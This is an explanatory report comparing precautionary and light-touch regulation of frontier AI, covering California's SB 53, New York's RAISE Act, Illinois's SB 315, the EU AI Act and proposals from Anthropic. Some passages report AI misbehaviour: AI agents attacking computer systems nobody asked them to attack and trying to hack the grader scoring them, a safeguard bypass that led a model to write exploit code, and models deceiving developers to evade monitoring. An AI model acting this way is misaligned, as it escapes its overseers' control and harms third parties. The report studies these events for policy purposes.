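# Regulating frontier AI before harm occurs: precautionary and light-touch approaches compared

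## What it means to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs

Frontier AI regulation means the rules that governments apply, or propose to apply, to companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these rules apply only after harm occurs, through lawsuits and penalties. Others apply earlier and require developers to publish their safety plans, test a model for dangerous abilities, or get a government's permission before releasing it. People disagree about how far the early rules should go. Some want developers to show that a model is safe before the public can use it. Others prefer disclosure, company risk management and liability, and expect a permission system to hold back useful technology. Both sides take most of their vocabulary from environmental law, drug regulation and nuclear safety.

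### Frontier models and where rules can apply

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. The dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. The word "could" matters because many of the paper's proposed duties start before anyone knows what a model can do. The definition leaves out narrow systems, even alarming ones such as a drug-discovery program that proposed over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit such systems better.

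Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise to write into law. Legislators have mostly used training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page on the EU's AI Act, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Compute is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, since better data or a cleverer algorithm can produce a leading model with less compute.

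Rules can apply at four stages of a model's life: training, internal deployment, public release and use. For training, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines requirements that would tighten as models improve. Companies would first notify the government of large planned training runs. Later they might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear plants already do. In time regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

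Internal deployment is the use of a model only inside the company that built it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe how models used this way can differ from those customers see. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to change the company's code or launch new training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. A rule that applies only from public release would miss that period, when a model may already be helping to build its successor. Kwon and Casper trace the gap to product law, which assumes that risk begins when a product reaches the market.

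Public release is the stage regulators can see most easily, but it is very hard to undo if the developer lets anyone download the model. Once people are using a model, the remaining tools are monitoring, incident reports, recalls and lawsuits. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments after release, because users and developers keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

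### Harm, risk and uncertainty

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it operates before harm occurs and *ex post* if it operates afterwards. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), sets out the usual reasons for preferring ex ante rules for AI. After an accident, the injured person has to prove what caused it, which is difficult and expensive when the system is opaque. The programmer may not have foreseen what the system would do. An ex ante rule avoids these problems and can influence how a company designs the system. However, officials have to set the standard before they know how the system will fail. The distinction between the two kinds of law is also not sharp, because the prospect of ex post liability gives a company a reason to take care before harm occurs.

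Harm has already happened to someone, while risk is the possibility of future harm, which regulators usually estimate across a whole population. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which Kaminski cites, the US Supreme Court held that a mere risk of future harm does not give a person standing to sue for damages. Someone who fears what a model might do therefore generally has to wait for an injury before claiming compensation, but a regulator can act earlier if a statute allows it.

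In formal analysis, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a chemical plant has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year, which a regulator can compare with the price of a better valve. This calculation requires a known probability. The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921, and John Maynard Keynes later wrote of matters with "no scientific basis" for calculating any probability. Insurers can price fire coverage because they have records of thousands of house fires, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier models. When experts dispute the probabilities, and perhaps even the list of possible outcomes, the usual term is deep uncertainty, and multiplying probability by loss no longer settles what to do.

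### The precautionary principle in its weak and strong forms

The precautionary principle is the best-known response to this problem, but people mean different things by it. *Whose Precaution After All?* (Wiener, 2003) cites a catalogue of 19 versions. A useful distinction is between a weak form, which allows regulators to act on incomplete evidence, and a strong form, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

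The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Ballotpedia's *Precautionary principle* reproduces. Under this form, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction but leaves the burden of proof roughly where it was, since the regulator still has to justify stepping in, even if it can do so with incomplete evidence. Wiener found a nearly identical text from 1990 unobjectionable but not very helpful, because full certainty never exists and the text doesn't specify which measure to take.

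The most quoted version of the strong form dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in Science & Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and says the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". It also calls for an open and democratic process that examines the alternatives, including doing nothing.

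The Wingspread statement does not specify how much proof is enough. In their announcement, the organisers wrote of vouching for an activity's "harmlessness", and Wiener objects mainly to that reading. He argues that requiring proof of no harm would amount to a ban because nothing could pass, including medicine and precautionary regulation itself. Requiring the same party to show that the risk is acceptable would be far milder. The ambiguity has carried over to AI. Kyler's *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control* applied the Wingspread wording to AI in August 2026 without specifying the standard a developer would have to meet.

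The EU's General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) defined the precautionary principle more exactly in *Artegodan* (2002), a case about the European Commission's withdrawal of permission to sell certain appetite suppressants. The court called it a general principle of law that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks" to health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests above economic ones. This goes further than the Rio Declaration because it creates a duty to act, though the measures must still be proportionate.

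The court distinguished between the burden of proof before and after a drug's approval. Before a drug goes on sale, the company must prove that it is safe and effective, mainly through trials. Once the drug is authorised, normally for five years, the authority must prove that there are grounds for withdrawing the authorisation. For this it needs only solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts, and it need not resolve the scientific question. The court insisted that this did not reverse the burden of proof.

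| Version | Who has to prove what | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak form (Rio) | The regulator must justify acting, on incomplete evidence if need be | The product stays available until the regulator acts |
| Strong form (Wingspread) | The proponent must show safety, to a standard the statement leaves open | The activity does not go ahead |
| *Artegodan*, before sale | The company must prove efficacy and safety | The drug stays off the market |
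| *Artegodan*, after approval | The authority must show reasonable doubt about the drug | The drug stays on sale unless the doubts are serious enough to tip the balance against it |

The last column matters most for frontier AI because, if a model's test results don't clearly show whether it is safe, the rule about unclear evidence determines whether it can be released to the public.

### Risk regulation and the "light touch"

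Kaminski uses "risk regulation" broadly, for three groups of tools. The first is precautionary tactics: bans, licences, and "sandboxes", in which a company tests a technology under supervision with some protection from enforcement. The second is risk assessment and mitigation, usually by the developer. The third is measures that apply once a product is on the market, such as monitoring and revocable licences. Many scholars use the term in a narrower sense that, unlike Kaminski's, contrasts with precaution. They mean laws that measure and reduce risks but largely accept them in exchange for benefits.

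Precautionary and light-touch approaches differ in which mistake a regulator is more anxious to avoid. Wiener distinguishes false negatives, where a risk that looked minor proves serious, from false positives, where a risk that looked serious proves minor. For frontier AI, a false negative means releasing a dangerous model, and a false positive means withholding a useful one. Precaution can also create new dangers. One of Wiener's examples is a ban on asbestos, which may prevent cancers but increase road deaths if the replacement brake linings work less well. Kaminski argues that treating harms as risks to manage is itself a policy choice, which can lead regulators to overlook some injuries.

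"Light-touch" has no fixed legal meaning. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, called it "a very light-touch approach" because it relies on transparency to achieve safety. According to an earlier Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans but required companies to explain what they did. Such a law is ex ante, since its duties apply before any harm occurs, but it is hardly precautionary in the strong sense, because developers can release a model without first satisfying an official.

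### Instruments, from promises to bans

The table below lists instruments available to regulators, from least to most constraining. The chemical and food examples are Kaminski's.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | Who decides on release | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitment | Keep its own promises | The developer | The risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency |
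| Disclosure | Publish or file safety plans, test results or incidents | The developer | California's SB 53 |
| Mandatory testing | Run required tests and report the results | The developer, unless another rule lets officials intervene | US chemicals law, in narrow circumstances |
| Approval | Satisfy an authority with evidence | The authority | New drugs, aircraft designs, nuclear reactors |
| Ban | Refrain altogether | The legislature, in advance | Food additives that research links to cancer, under a US law of 1958 |

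At the weak end of regulation, promises bind only those who make them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes overseeing AI laboratories by contract, but acknowledges that a laboratory facing a stop to years of work can withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. The paper concludes that durable oversight will need laws that include licensing and sanctions.

When approval is required, the state rather than the company decides whether a product can go ahead. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval as a licensing and certification system that legally clears a product for development, production and marketing. In American aviation law, a type certificate approves an aircraft's design, and a production certificate then allows the manufacturer to build copies of it. Under the paper's approach to AI, developers would make a safety case for a model's release before they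 begin to develop it.

A regulator can license a model for certain uses only, or on condition that the developer keeps particular safeguards in place. The stage at which a regulator requires approval matters as much as the instrument it uses. Requiring approval for training runs would constrain a company far more than requiring it for public releases. Kwon and Casper give the example of a US federal bill whose enforcement would begin only with external release, so a developer could go on using a model internally however dangerous it was.

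### Europe and America

People often describe Europe as regulating early and the United States as waiting for proof of harm. In 1999 the EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, drew roughly this contrast, saying that Americans would allow a product if nobody had proven a risk, while Europeans would refuse to authorise it if there was a chance of one. The law partly supports this description. The EU treaties name the precautionary principle as a basis of environmental policy, and the United States has never adopted it as a general rule. In 1980 the US Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before regulating.

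Two of the strictest precautionary systems anywhere are American. Kaminski points out that US drug law and reactor licensing both prohibit a product until the regulator judges it safe enough. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a paper from the think tank AEI that doubts the principle's value for AI, uses the US Food and Drug Administration, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as its example of precaution. Wiener lists new drugs, nuclear power, lead in petrol and the ozone layer among the risks on which America has been more cautious than Europe. Europe has been more cautious about genetically modified food, hormones in beef and toxic chemicals.

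Scholars disagree about whether these cases add up to a trend. The political scientist David Vogel, in *The politics of precaution*, found that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe's were stricter afterwards. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, disputed this using a sample of 100 risks from 1970 to 2004. Europe and America were equally precautionary throughout on about a third of the risks. One was consistently stricter on roughly another 20 percent, split almost evenly between the two. Where the balance changed, it shifted slightly more often towards greater European precaution, but only 5 percent of the risks showed the full reversal Vogel had described.

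Wiener and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how each side chose its cases. A representative sample is better evidence about two whole legal systems, so the simple contrast between them looks wrong. Vogel's method may still reveal something about the prominent, politically charged risks he studied, and frontier AI is closer to those than to the average risk in a sample of a hundred. Government approval of AI models would not be foreign to American law, and Europe's reputation for precaution has not guaranteed it there. In 2023, Kaminski compared leading American and European AI laws and proposals, including the draft EU AI Act, and found that none contained a true licensing regime.

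## What the law requires of frontier developers in late 2026

No law in the European Union, the United States or Britain requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a frontier model, so Kaminski's 2023 finding still holds at the end of 2026. Existing duties mostly concern testing, publishing and reporting, and some have not started yet. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's main duties don't start until 2028.

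### California's SB 53

The three state laws, which the American Enterprise Institute compared in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), share most of their definitions and much of their wording. California's, the first, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any later fine-tuning counts towards that total, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and left them for later legislation.

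The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that people could already find elsewhere don't count. The definition also excludes harms such as a model wrongly rejecting thousands of loan applications, however large the applicants' losses.

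A large developer must write and publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how far third parties took part.

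SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, but it legally requires the company to follow the safety framework it has published. The weakness is that the company can change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with its reasons. On a plain reading, a developer whose framework ruled out a release could rewrite the framework, release the model and publish its reasons afterwards. It could not lie about what it had done, because the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

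Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as an incident only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

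The law covers internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper found many rules miss. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public has no right to see these summaries. Because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report.

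Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in that class. The law does not authorize officials to examine a model before release or hold it back. Because the state depends heavily on what companies disclose, the law protects employees who manage safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

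*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to choose their own risk management while enabling government to check their claims. The checking is less developed so far, and the report recommends that California strengthen it. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Neither obliges a developer to hire an auditor, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, though according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, they should stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, whose findings a court may consider in a later lawsuit without treating them as conclusive. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from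 2029. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that the state published recommendations for stronger legislation in November, but these are not law.

### New York's RAISE Act and the bar it lost

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was much stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that such obligations were "fundamentally different" from having to describe risks. A company could have published every required document on time and still have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model. The meaning of "unreasonable"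 was unclear, and A&O Shearman expected later regulation or lawsuits to settle it.

New York removed that bar in an amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. When she signed the original bill, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she had already agreed changes with the legislature. The amendment replaced the whole article, and the new text, which the New York State Senate publishes, contains no safety standard that a model must meet before release. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead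 of $30 million.

What remains of New York's law is close to California's. Morrison Foerster found the required frameworks and transparency reports identical, and both states use the same thresholds for compute and revenue. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own, but a dedicated office inside the state's Department of Financial Services has a general power to make rules, which California's agency lacks.

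One provision of New York's act resembles a licence, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the act does not provide for officials to refuse it on safety grounds. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which a company with half a billion dollars in revenue could easily afford.

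How strict the act becomes will depend partly on rules the office has yet to write. When the office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, Hochul suggested that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It isn't clear that the act allows this, because the office can make rules to implement the existing provisions, and the only additional requirements the act mentions concern reporting and publication. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the filing portal is open, that large developers must register by 1 January, and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

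### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois followed the same template in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the act goes significantly further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly has the same thresholds for catastrophic risk, 50 people or $1 billion. Latham & Watkins reported that only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

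The Illinois duties take effect in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules in 2027, and the safety framework and audits in 2028. If a company becomes a large developer later, it has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes with redactions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois Senate Democrats say the auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York.

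The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. In California, an outsider might never find out that a company had skipped a test it promised in its framework, whereas in Illinois an auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements. But the company still writes the framework, so a developer that faithfully followed lax thresholds could probably pass.

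### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules require more of developers, who must reduce risks as well as describe them. They also apply to more models, because the compute threshold is lower than the American one and developers with low revenue are not exempt. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", a term that covers large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is far broader than the catastrophes covered by the state laws. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, and may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

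Article 55 of the Act sets out the main duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The article does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

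Much of the detail comes from a code of practice that independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a signatory decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept and commits to proceeding with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company also sends the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It must make a case for safety to a regulator, which no American state requires, but it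 does not have to wait for a response. The company again sets its own standard of acceptable risk, though the Commission can object if it thinks that standard falls short of the Act.

For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has started by sending information requests to more than 30 companies. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

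The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The best-known change postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The basic duties for models with systemic risk stayed in place, so the delay does little to help frontier developers unless they also sell products for those uses.

### Voluntary access in Washington and London

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials can test a model and warn the company about what they find, but the company can decline to take part or release the model anyway. Officials can still use laws written for other purposes. In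 June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

The federal government may also try to overturn the state laws. An earlier order from President Trump directs agencies to challenge state rules that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government opposes the states that require them.

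Britain also relies on voluntary testing, but has more experience with it. The government founded its AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 to study the most capable models, and developers give it access by agreement. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Unlike California's attorney general under SB 53, the institute has technical staff who can look for dangerous capabilities directly. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model or to delay a release if the results are bad.

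### From disclosure to approval

| Regime | Who is covered | Before release | Who checks | Power to stop a release | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK testing | Developers that agree | Give access for tests | AI Security Institute | None | None |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers that agree | Give up to 30 days' access | Federal government | None in the order | None |
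| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework and transparency report | Attorney general, relying on company reports | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus registration | State office and attorney general | None on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2027 and 2028) | As in California | Much as in California | Annual independent auditor and attorney general | None; civil penalties only | $1 million, then $3 million |
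| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model and mitigate systemic risks | European Commission | No prior approval, but the Commission can order withdrawal | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The British and federal arrangements are voluntary, so a company can refuse them. California and New York require disclosure and hold large developers to their own promises. Illinois also requires verification. The EU goes furthest, with mandatory testing and a power of recall, but it does not require approval before release, so the developer makes the initial decision to release a model.

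New York's original bar would have been stricter than the EU's rules but weaker than a licence in one respect, and much weaker than both in another. It set a legal limit on the risk a developer could take, which is stricter than a duty to test, but it did not require an official to apply that limit before release. The developer would have judged its own model, and a court might have disagreed later, possibly after the harm had occurred. Under all six arrangements in the table, a developer with unclear test results can put its model on the market without waiting for a regulator to resolve the doubt.

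## The case for requiring proof of safety before release

Some researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies want to reverse that default, so that a developer with doubtful test results would have to hold the model back. Much of their argument comes from the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, whose 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and several of the companies they proposed to regulate. Supporters argue that a model can have dangerous abilities nobody predicted, and that nobody can reliably recall it once it is public. They also argue that a company racing its rivals doesn't pay for all the harm it risks, and that money can't compensate for the worst of that harm. The case depends on all these premises together. If a product surprised its maker but was easy to recall, good monitoring might be enough.

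### Why wait for proof

A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly. Their paper acknowledged that other researchers doubt these jumps are real. Even without such jumps, developers couldn't test for everything a model might do before release, because people keep finding new ways to use it afterward. Users discovered that asking a language model to reason step by step improved its answers without any retraining. Years after GPT-3 came out, someone found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

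Safeguards can also fail in unplanned ways. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past a safeguard on Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5. The South African news site TechCentral reported that, according to Anthropic, the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same.

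A model is hardest to recall once other people have its weights. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Thieves can also take a model before its release, and rivals can catch up on their own. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it on many tests. Since running a model costs far less than training one, many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it.

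This premise is weaker for models that stay on the developer's servers. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic disabled both worldwide overnight. A company can withdraw a hosted model quickly if it has kept the weights secure, but it can't undo what users have already done with the model.

Competition weakens a company's reasons for caution. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes a commercial and geopolitical race in which progress is outpacing understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. A company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, while much of the damage from an accident would fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to earn $2 billion from a release that carries a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss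 is $10 billion for society but at most $500 million for the company, because it can't lose more than it owns. The release therefore looks profitable to the company even if the courts would take everything it has.

Money can't make up for some losses, however rich the company is. It can't revive the dead, and nobody knows how a society would recover from losing control of a powerful AI system. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that such losses are getting closer. His main example was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take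 over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a forecast, and the incident itself is better evidence for the premise about unexpected behaviour, since the attacks had nothing to do with the agents' task.

These premises also explain why supporters want to regulate the technology as well as its uses. Laws on hiring, medicine or policing can cover AI in those settings. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue that such laws are not enough, because some risks come from the technology itself. Anderljung and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a practical reason. Nobody can list all the users of a general-purpose model in advance, and some of them are criminals, who are much harder to regulate than hospitals or banks. The developer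 is easier to find and controls the model before any user does.

### The licences proposed in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a government licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. To get and keep a release licence, a company would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards. A development licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. A release licence might not be enough, they argued, because a model could be stolen before release, companies use models internally before releasing them, and a company might never release a model if it can sell what the model produces. American law already controls some research in this way. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register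 with the government and accept inspections.

The paper reserved licensing for activities where evidence suggested large-scale harm was possible and other approaches looked inadequate. According to the paper, licensing the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers excessively, and governments that acted too early could lock in poor standards.

The scheme treated unclear evidence more mildly than the phrase "proof of safety" suggests. A developer would have to prove that it had followed the standards, but would not have to remove every doubt about its model. If assessors found no severe risk but remained notably uncertain, the developer could still release the model, with limits on who could receive its weights and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months. If they found severe risks in some uses, the developer could release it with strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities.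 A model would stay off the market only if it posed severe risks that the developer could not reduce with enough confidence, and the developer should then consider deleting it.

### Anthropic's framework

In June, after several years of pressing mainly for transparency laws, Anthropic (2026) published a much more detailed design, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to build a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's. The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no products yet, which California's revenue test would not.

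Anthropic's proposed duties cover four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems escaping human control, and the automation of research. A model that can do research could speed up the other three dangers, though automated research isn't a catastrophe in itself. California's law doesn't list automated research. Developers would test for each risk and publish a summary of the results. At least every six months, they would also publish a report on the risk that remains after their safeguards. The public version should let outsiders reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as they would if they knew everything the developer knows. This is a demanding standard, because the company may remove trade secrets and security details from that version.

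Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and publish a review stating any disagreement with the report's main claims. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might shop around for the least demanding evaluator. Its proposed remedies include official ratings of evaluators, random assignment in high-stakes cases, and a common fund to pay for the work. Eventually, a government agency might do the evaluations itself.

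Anthropic is less definite about the power to stop a model. It offers options and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter version. In the fullest one, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
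- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Only the last of the four grounds for acting concerns danger directly. Suppose an evaluator spends three months with full access to a model and still can't tell whether it would help a novice grow a deadly virus. None of the four grounds clearly applies, so the model can stay on the market. If the company had allowed the evaluator only a week, the agency could act. The developer would therefore have to show that a competent evaluator had examined the model properly, which is easier than showing that the model is safe.

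The timing is also looser than in a licensing system. A developer must publish test results when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the outside evaluator reviews the developer's most recent risk report, which may be months old. On a plain reading, a developer could release a new model to the public before anyone independent has reviewed it. Amodei put the aim more strongly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared AI models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing and a power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's published text doesn't clearly require anything like the certificate that an aircraft design needs.

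Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, which lawmakers could combine as they chose:

- The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders itself. In an emergency it could impose a provisional order, which would lapse if a court didn't uphold it in time.
- It could act only on the four listed grounds, and not on its own assessment of the risk.
- It would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions through fast-track judicial review.

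These limits would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But because the agency could not act on its own judgement, it would have no grounds to intervene if its staff saw a danger that the company and the evaluator had both missed.

### The five principles of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei moved the proposed checks earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News described what each would involve:

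| Principle | What the law would require |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Developers assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents. |
| Testing and auditing | A government body or an approved third party tests and audits models. The authority can halt release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable. |
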